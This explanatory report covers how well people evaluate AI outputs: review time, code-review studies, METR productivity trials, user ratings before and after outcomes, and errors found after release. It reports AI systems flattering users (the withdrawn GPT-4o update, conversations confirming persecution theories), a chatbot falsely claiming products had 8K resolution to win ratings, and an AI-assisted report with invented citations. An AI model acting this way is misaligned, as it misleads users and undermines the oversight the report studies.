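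When an editor fails to improve an output, seeded errors can help show whether the output is good or the editor has reached the limit of their ability to evaluate it. If editors leave the seeded errors in place, their failure to improve the other outputs is weak evidence that those outputs are good.

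## Time spent on each evaluation

Evaluators also miss errors because they have too little time to look for them. Time per output is one of the easiest indicators to collect, since rating software can log it without a gold label or a second rater, but it is also one of the most ambiguous. Reviewers may speed up because they have given up on checking, or because they have easier work, better tools or more practice. If they slow down, the outputs may be harder or longer, or the reviewers may have become more careful. Time can also stay the same while evaluation gets worse, as it did on the reading task in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment.

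### Accuracy against time allowed

Knowing how much extra time helps raters is more useful than knowing only how long they spend. To measure this, a tester takes outputs whose faults are known, gives raters randomly chosen time limits, and plots the detection rate at each limit. The plot should also show the false alarm rate, because raters with time to spare may start objecting to sound outputs.

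To test whether more time makes raters more accurate, the tester has to set the time limits, because raters who choose their own pace spend longest on the outputs that confuse them. Their longer reviews can therefore be wrong more often, even if every extra minute helps.

A simple curve for the detection rate after $t$ minutes is

$$d(t) = c\,(1-e^{-t/\tau}).$$

The ceiling $c$ is the share of faults that raters would find with unlimited time, and $\tau$ is the time they need to find 63 percent of those. The table compares an old model ($c=0.9$, $\tau=15$) with two possible successors. In one, the faults take three times as long to find ($\tau=45$). In the other, raters would never find more than half of the faults ($c=0.5$).

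| Minutes allowed | Old model | Faults slower to find | Half the faults beyond the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 57% | 26% | 32% |
| 30 | 78% | 44% | 43% |
| 60 | 88% | 66% | 49% |
| 120 | 90% | 84% | 50% |

With a 30-minute time limit, the two successors look the same. Doubling the limit raises detection by 22 points for one and 6 for the other. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a tester needs about 75 faulty outputs at each time limit to detect a rise from 44 to 66 percent. The team should give its raters more time if detection rises that much. If it barely moves, the raters have reached the evaluator limit, and the team needs more knowledgeable raters or better tools for its current ones.

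Every such curve levels off eventually, so a plateau is a warning only when the share of faults found is low. The old model's curve is also nearly flat after an hour, but by then raters have found almost 90% of the faults.

None of the studies below both varied the time allowed and checked the verdicts against known answers. The times they report therefore show how much effort people put in, but not how much that effort improved accuracy.

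### Translation and professional work

In the side-by-side translation study by Zouhar and colleagues, professional translators took 77.8 seconds per passage when they saw one translation at a time and 53.7 seconds when they saw three. Someone who sees three translations together has to read the original only once. Raters also disagreed less with one another when they saw three, so the faster reviews were probably no worse.

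The other measurements are less clear. Raters who saw three translations at once marked 1.5 errors per passage, down from 1.9. With two on screen, they took nearly the same time (55.4 seconds) but became less consistent. When a rater scored the same translation twice, the scores differed by 14.1 points on average, up from 9.7. A manager who tracked only review time would have seen it fall by about 30 percent but would not have seen the loss of consistency.

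Times also vary with the raters and the material. In a smaller trial with other translators and a different selection of translations, the same one-at-a-time method took 167.3 seconds per passage, more than twice as long. In *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), ten bilingual speakers rated 540 translations, switching between two rating programs. They averaged 144.9 seconds per item in one and 124.4 in the other, so the software may matter too, though with so few raters the difference could be chance. A team that changes its raters, texts or software along with the model cannot tell whether the model caused a change in rating time.

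Professional work takes far longer to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a spreadsheet. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by professionals, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Experts grading a task for the first time took an average of 109 minutes, according to OpenAI's monitoring software. The professionals who did the tasks reported taking an average of 404 minutes.

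Even with that much time, two graders agreed only 71 percent of the time. When OpenAI showed other experts a sample of GPT-5 outputs that had lost to the human version, they rated the GPT-5 output higher about 23 percent of the time. Some of this disagreement is probably due to taste, since graders considered style and layout as well as correctness.

The same figures show why people are tempted to hurry. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes per task and matched or beat the bar that OpenAI used, a win over the human version, 39 percent of the time. If an expert spends 109 minutes checking each result and redoes the other 61 percent, the expected time is

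$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes},$$

or 11 percent less than doing the task without AI. With a ten-minute check and the same acceptance rate, the saving would appear to be 35 percent. That calculation leaves out the cost of any faults the shorter check misses.

### Proofs that nobody can read in full

The extreme case comes from mathematics. The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales, helped by his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof of hundreds of pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After about four years they were 99 percent certain that the proof was correct, but they could not certify all of the computer calculations and had run out of energy.

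The journal published the proof in 2005. Hales had meanwhile started a project to write every step in a form that a computer could check, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. The referees had become strongly confident in the proof after years of work, but more years of the same work were unlikely to make them certain.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with a four-page note but no conventional paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. Someone reading a line every second for eight hours a day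 would need 590 days to read it all.

新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that one independent program checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in just under 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the day after the release.

People still had to judge whether the theorem was really the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the conclusion is what mathematicians mean. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, defines the hypothesis in a form equivalent to

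$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s \notin \{-2,-4,-6,\ldots\},\quad s \neq 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

A reader has to confirm that $\zeta$ is the usual zeta function and that the statement lists the right exceptions. If a missing exception made the statement false, no valid proof could exist and the checkers would reject any attempt. But if the statement had one exception too many, it could be provable yet weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, and the checkers would accept a proof of it.

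*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis well before the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement. The communities then had to check that nothing in the 17 million lines, such as an altered definition or an added assumption, had changed what was being proved. They wrote a separate file that stated the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

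The release also covered related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, for which Alpöge had supplied new formal statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause and shows that changing a "less than" to "less than or equal to" can let in genuine exceptions. So people needed to read about twenty lines, plus the definitions behind them. Few other AI outputs come with such a short, exact account of what would make them correct.

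### Reviews of AI-written code

Software teams keep detailed records of how people review AI output. A developer or AI agent proposes a change to a shared program by submitting a pull request. A reviewer can approve it, comment or ask for changes before the team merges it. The hosting site records when each step happened, but not how long the reviewer spent reading.

Elapsed time is a poor substitute for a measure of attention, because a pull request can wait for hours while its reviewer does something else. Studies also disagree on how AI affects elapsed time. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found similar review times for pull requests from agents and from people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that public projects merged agents' requests several times faster than people's. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal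 and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written requests at one company took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merge, after adjusting for author, month and size.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written requests in public projects in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the median time between a request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Yu and colleagues think that requests waited longer in the queue and then got less scrutiny, though someone who looked only at elapsed time might conclude that reviewers had become more careful.

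The agents may also have improved, which would produce the same pattern. A general loosening of standards is unlikely, because the requests did not get smaller and approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which they take as a sign of less inspection. But reviewers who found less to object to would also approve more and comment less, however closely they read. The study had no measure of code quality that could distinguish between the two explanations. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found the same rise in approval, but it used the same 11,429 reviews, so it is not independent confirmation. It also checked whether reviewers' wording changed before their approval rates did, and concluded that approval rates shifted first.

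Agarwal and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction. The share of merged agent requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written requests. Both trends could be real if more requests got a reviewer while each reviewer looked less closely. For 40.1 percent of agents' requests, however, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' requests seem to get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

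*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents, though someone may have read the code without leaving a trace. In projects with requests from both agents and people, a human reviewer took part in about 30 percent of the agents' requests and 31 percent of the people's. But 26 percent of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent on human-written requests. Counting comments therefore overstates how much people evaluate agents' work.

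Reviewers can also end up giving each line less attention when code-change requests get longer. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI projects, excluding accounts that submit requests in bulk. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 rate on requests with signs of AI use and 46 percent on the others. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the requests without signs of AI use, the same share as before. The decline in comments could be partly due to better code, or to AI reviewers making the routine comments first.

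Reviewers may also spend their time differently when an AI wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight activities by how much time each took. Running the code ranked about one place higher when an AI had written it. The ranks do not show whether total review time changed, but a short review that includes running the program may find more problems than a long one that doesn't.

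### A growing review backlog

Suppose a team has 160 hours a month to review 320 AI outputs, so each output gets 30 minutes. The monthly number of outputs then doubles every six months, but the reviewing hours stay the same. A team that reviews all $N$ outputs in $H$ hours has $60H/N$ minutes for each one. The table assumes that 10 percent of outputs are faulty and that detection follows the old model's curve above.

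| Month | Outputs | Minutes per output | Detection rate | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 30 | 78% | 25 | 7 |
| 6 | 640 | 15 | 57% | 36 | 28 |
| 12 | 1,280 | 7.5 | 35% | 45 | 83 |
| 18 | 2,560 | 3.75 | 20% | 51 | 205 |

Average review time falls by seven eighths, and reviewers handle eight times as many outputs with no queue. They also miss almost thirty times as many faults each month as they used to, although neither the model nor the reviewers' skill has changed. A manager could easily mistake the faster reviews for efficiency, because the queue is empty and reviewers catch twice as many faults as before.

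If the team insists on 30 minutes per output instead, it can review only 320 a month. After a year, nearly 5,000 outputs are waiting, which would take more than 15 months to review. Review time per output looks healthy, and the shortage of reviewer time shows only in how long outputs wait.

Many teams will do something in between, reviewing some outputs properly and skimming the rest. In month 12, the team could give 287 outputs the full 30 minutes and the other 993 a minute each. The average is still 7.5 minutes, but the detection rate is 22 percent instead of 35, because reviewers find more faults in the first few minutes on an output than in the last few. The team could do better by giving its full reviews to the outputs most likely to be faulty. The average alone doesn't show which way the team worked, so the team should also report how many reviews were very short.

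The company that He and colleagues studied shows a similar pressure on review time. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the volume of requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold. If each reviewer's hours stayed the same, the time available per request fell by about half. The median request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

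The share of requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a review with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month but roughly doubled their approvals without comment. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. Still, reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of detailed feedback to give, and the extra requests got little of it.

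Automated review makes the average review time even harder to interpret. At this company, the share of requests that got an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports a comparable shift, based on Meta's own data about its own tool. The number and size of code changes at Meta were growing each year, and the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Meta let the tool review more than 535,000 changes it considered low-risk, and the median review time for these was 35 percent lower than for changes that people reviewed. Combining the two kinds of review would lower the average without showing whether people had become faster or slower, so a team should report human review time separately, along with the number of outputs that no person examined.

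## Perceived and measured benefit to users

Most people who use AI judge its work only for themselves. After a task, they form an impression of whether the AI helped and decide whether to use it again. Researchers can test that impression against an outcome, such as how long the task took, whether the code was secure, or how well a student did on an exam.

Let $B$ be the measured effect of using AI, such as the percentage by which it shortens a task, and let $\hat B$ be the effect that users believe it had. The gap between them is

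$$\Delta = \hat B - B.$$

A positive gap means that users overestimate the benefit, which may still be large. For example, users who think AI cut their working time by 50 percent when it cut it by 30 percent have a gap of 20 percentage points. There is also no gap when a tool is useless and users correctly believe that it did nothing for them.

Users find it hard to judge how much AI helps them because they do each task only once. Someone who finishes a report in two hours with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Researchers can estimate the difference by comparing groups that work with and without AI, or they can show users the consequences of an answer and ask them to judge it again.

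| Design | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assign tasks to "AI" or "no AI" at random, then ask the same people how much AI helped | Tasks fixed before the assignment, and a question about those same tasks | People may avoid the condition they dislike |
| Have one group predict the effect and another do the tasks | Similar groups and identical tasks | It shows the average misjudgment but not who made it |
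| Collect ratings before and after users see the outcome | An outcome that the AI's answer cannot disguise | It misses harm that users don't recognize |
| Ask users only | A clear question | It provides no measured effect |

### Experienced programmers and early-2025 tools

The best-known test of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

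Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Together, the developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took about two hours each, and the developers earned $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in the first half of 2025.

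| | Effect of AI on task time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

The gap between the developers' belief and the measurement is 39 percentage points. The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the slowdown may have been tiny. But even at 2 percent, the gap would be 22 points, ignoring any uncertainty in the developers' average belief. The evidence is therefore stronger that they misjudged the tools than that the tools slowed them down much.

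The developers logged the measured times themselves, task by task, and these times contradicted their belief about AI's effect. With about 15 tasks each, all of different difficulty, they could hardly have seen the pattern. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, so they were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged the difference that AI made.

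Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI's output was also unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Screen recordings showed them spending less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking output and sitting idle. The trial was too small to show how much each factor contributed.

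The developers may still have gained something other than time. Some said working with AI took less effort. As a group, the developers also wrote 47 percent more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, which could mean more thorough work or just wordier code. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that the slowdown holds in other settings, such as new projects or unfamiliar code, or with later models.

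### Where the misjudgment lies

A study of much simpler tasks, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), may help explain why people overestimate the time AI saves. It used 24 short tasks, such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. In the study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and another 1,001 did them, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window, while a hidden timer ran.

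| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided time well, but they expected AI-assisted tasks to take half as long as they actually took. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average and dealing with the answer took 37.6 seconds, so either step alone took most of the time people had expected for the whole task. On the easier version of each task, AI made people ten seconds slower.

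Trying the tool did not correct the error. In another experiment, people who had to use AI for their first two tasks were less inclined to agree that later tasks were faster to do alone. They also chose AI for 44.5 percent of those later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent among people who had started without it.

These predictions were about tasks that most people could do in a minute or two, and the saving will be larger when the work takes hours. Even on these short tasks, people assigned to use AI still benefited somewhat, rating their mental effort 0.62 points lower on a seven-point scale, though others had predicted a reduction of 0.90. Users who feel that AI made a task easier may be right, but they may then wrongly conclude that it also made them faster.

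### Newer tools and reluctant participants

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It reported the results in Becker, Rush and colleagues' *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new developers 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include no effect.

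METR (2026) calls these data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and what they worked on. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, and a pay cut to $50 an hour probably made them even less willing. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some participants did not finish tasks for which they could not use AI, and those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

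When developers hold back tasks from a trial, their accurate estimates of AI's benefit can look too high. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take 10 hours each without AI and 9 with it, and another ten that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total by 63 percent, from 300 hours to 110. If the developer submits only the first ten tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10 percent. A developer who correctly reports saving 63 percent of all working time will then seem to have overestimated the saving by 53 percentage points.

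METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speedup are more likely too low than too high. The developers with the most faith in AI were the least willing to be tested, so this study design becomes less reliable as enthusiasm for AI grows, whether or not the enthusiasm is justified.

### What users report in 2026

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, respondents gave lower median estimates, from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

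Speed and value differ partly because people take on new tasks when AI makes them cheap. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the rest of the week, the academic's overall speed-up is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9,$$

even if the website is of little use to anyone. The academic's report of the time saved would be accurate, but it would say little about the benefit. METR separates the two in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, which distinguishes gains on the tasks people did before, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work.

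The survey did not measure outcomes, so it cannot show how large the gap is, but there are some signs that respondents exaggerated. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Only two had public work that it could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they corrected, or overcorrected, for the overconfidence that the 2025 trial revealed. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded.

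An AI's estimates of time saved can also be unreliable. METR used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to do the work recorded in 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, a programming agent, in January 2026. The model's estimates implied that the staff had worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. Several of the staff also estimated their own savings, and all their figures were lower than the model's. This doesn't show that they underestimated, because the model's figures were probably too high. For instance, the model tended to count a task as a success if the user simply left. METR treats the model's figures as a rough upper limit.

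Companies also use staff surveys to judge how much AI speeds up their research. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier work had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

Later evidence that relies less on self-assessment points to real gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was as good as before, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues disagree. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined staff surveys with internal data on model performance, much of which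 Anthropic redacted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the assessment's central estimate as about twice the previous pace of improvement on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis.

The latest experiment avoids the problem of people's reluctance to work without AI by giving it to everyone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold tasks back. But because the experiment compares two models, it cannot test a user's claim to be three times as fast with AI as without it. It could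 test participants' beliefs about how much faster one model makes them than the other if they also estimated how long they would have needed with the model they didn't use.

An individual's speed can also be a poor guide to what an organization gains. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully reach the firms' software output. With AI agents, the extra code was held up at review. A programmer may correctly feel faster without seeing the work this creates for colleagues.

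### Medicine, security and learning

Users can time their own work, but they find it harder to judge whether they chose the right treatment, wrote secure code or learned anything.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), 1,298 people read descriptions of medical problems and said what the condition might be and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used a chatbot running one of three 2024 models, and a control group used whatever source they would normally choose. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and they were no better than the control group at naming a condition or choosing what to do.

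This trial measures the benefit to users but not their belief about it, so it cannot by itself show a gap between the two. It does show that users who consult an accurate model don't necessarily get accurate help, since they may leave out a symptom or overlook the right suggestion among several. Newer models may ask better questions, but only another trial with real users can show whether that helps.

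*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) compared how secure people's code was with how secure they believed it to be. In the study, 47 people solved security-related programming problems, some of them with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Codex is several generations out of date, so the result doesn't show how secure code written with current tools is. However, users of any model could overestimate the security of their code in the same way, because insecure code usually runs just as well as secure code and gives them no reason to doubt it.

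AI help with an exercise can improve students' answers while reducing how much they learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI. On a later exam without AI, they did 17 percent worse than that group, but they did not think they had learned less.

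A second version of the tutor gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. It raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely removed the harm in the exam. These students thought they had done better in the exam than the others, but they had not. Both groups were too optimistic, but only the first scored worse, so a school could not have identified the harmful tutor from the size of the misjudgment alone.

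### Ratings before and after the consequences

Some consequences appear soon enough for the same user to rate an answer before and after seeing them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with 200 people in a simulated online shop. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but the products' features were hidden, so they had to ask a chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the study used this choice to measure regret.

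Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings given immediately after the conversation. The other half used the same base model trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. In both cases, another AI model simulated the users during training.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
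| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

A developer who collected only the initial rating would have judged the two chatbots equally good, but the first chatbot left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Its users' initial ratings did not correlate significantly with how much they benefited, while the other chatbot's ratings did. In one example from the study, a model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

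Having users rate a chatbot after they see the outcome also limits what it can gain by misleading them. If users rate it on what they expect to happen, it can earn a higher rating by raising their expectations. This doesn't work if they rate it on what happened, provided that the outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes during training because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting people suffer from bad advice would be unethical.

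A fall in ratings is easy to interpret in this shop, because a product either meets the requirement or doesn't. In other settings, ratings can also fall because of bad luck. Good investment advice can turn out badly, for example, and users may then mark it down. A developer could account for this by comparing the fall for a new model with the fall for the old one on similar questions. The size of the fall in this study also doesn't show how large it would be for current products, because the models were small and the researchers had trained them for this one task.

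### Conversations that users rated well

Outside an experiment, developers see many user ratings but little of what happens to users afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave users with false beliefs about reality, or lead them to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions that they would otherwise make by their own values. In some cases, Claude confirmed users' theories that they were being persecuted. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seem to have sent word for word.

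Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Users also liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

The higher ratings do not prove that users misjudged these conversations. The study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and the ratings come only from people who chose to give them. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may want to defer to an AI. A person who asks for a finished message and gets a good one has received what they wanted.

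In some conversations the consequences were visible. The researchers describe about 50 cases in which users sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached. Many of these users quickly regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me", and would probably have given a lower rating the second time. In about 50 other cases, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality and appeared to act on them, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most of these users expressed no regret and kept their beliefs, so they would probably have given the conversation another thumbs-up if asked to rate it again.

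## Errors found after deployment

Some errors get past raters, experts and adjudicators before release and are found only when someone relies on the output. For example, a judge looks up a cited case and cannot find it, or a scholar learns that a government report cites a book she never wrote. But the number of errors found this way can rise while evaluation stays the same, and it can stay almost flat for months after evaluation has become much worse.

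### Why discoveries lag behind errors

A count of discovered errors depends on how many errors went out, how likely anyone is to notice them and how long noticing takes. Let $N_s$ be the number of outputs released in month $s$, $e_s$ the share with an undetected error, and $h_k$ the chance that an error comes to light $k$ months after release. The expected number of discoveries in month $t$ is

$$D_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} N_{t-k}\, e_{t-k}\, h_k .$$

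The sum of all the $h_k$ is the chance that an error is ever found. In practice this sum is below one, and the count of errors found contains no information about the errors that are never found.

Suppose a company releases 10,000 outputs a month, 1 percent of them with an undetected error, and 5 percent of all undiscovered errors come to light each month. Eventually discoveries settle at 100 a month, the same as the number of new errors, and they come from a backlog of 2,000. Then the share with an undetected error doubles to 2 percent. In the first month, 200 new errors join the 1,900 left over from before, and 5 percent of 2,100 is 105. In month $n$ after the change, discoveries number

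$$D_n = 200 - 100 \times 0.95^n ,$$

which is 126 in month 6 and passes 150 only in month 14. By then the company has released 1,400 more errors than it would have at the old rate, and about 970 of those are still undiscovered.

Other changes affect the count very differently. The last column of the table shows the count if errors stay at 100 a month but publicity raises the monthly chance of discovery from 5 to 10 percent.

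| Month after the change | Error rate doubles | Number of outputs doubles | Chance of discovery doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 200 |
| 6 | 126 | 126 | 159 |
| 14 | 151 | 151 | 125 |
| 24 | 171 | 171 | 109 |

Publicity immediately doubles the count of errors found, even though the outputs have not become worse. The count then falls as people work through the backlog, which can look like an improvement. A real doubling of the error rate raises the count by five, but the count alone is not enough to tell this rise from one caused by wider use.

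Even a confirmed rise in the error rate does not show that reviewers have become less reliable. If 5 percent of outputs are faulty and reviewers approve 20 percent of those, 1 percent of all outputs are both faulty and approved. That figure doubles if reviewers approve 40 percent of the faulty outputs, or if they still approve 20 percent but the model produces twice as many faulty ones.

### A chatbot update withdrawn within days

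People notice a fault soonest when it affects many conversations in a widely used product. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, described earlier, began reaching users on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a release of about five days gave the company far more evidence than its small user trial had.

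None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time. Some expert testers felt uneasy, but they were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI has since said it will treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

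Evidence from after deployment probably can't reveal a fault in much less than five days. A milder form of the same fault could have lasted much longer, since users often like flattering answers.

### A government report corrected twice

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalizes job seekers who do not meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Correspondence released by the department shows that a journalist raised a welfare academic's concerns about the report on 22 August, seven weeks later. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article under a false title, and the journalist pointed out that the article contained arguments against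 the kind of policy under review.

A specialist who knew the field's literature noticed the fault after Deloitte had delivered the report and the department had paid the final instalment. A reader without that knowledge would have had to look up each reference to find the invented ones, because they looked like the others.

Deloitte at first told the department that the errors were poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September it told the Department of Finance that staff had used generative AI to summarize a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The new version of the report removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. The department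 asked for A$97,587 back, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of the roughly A$440,000 contract.

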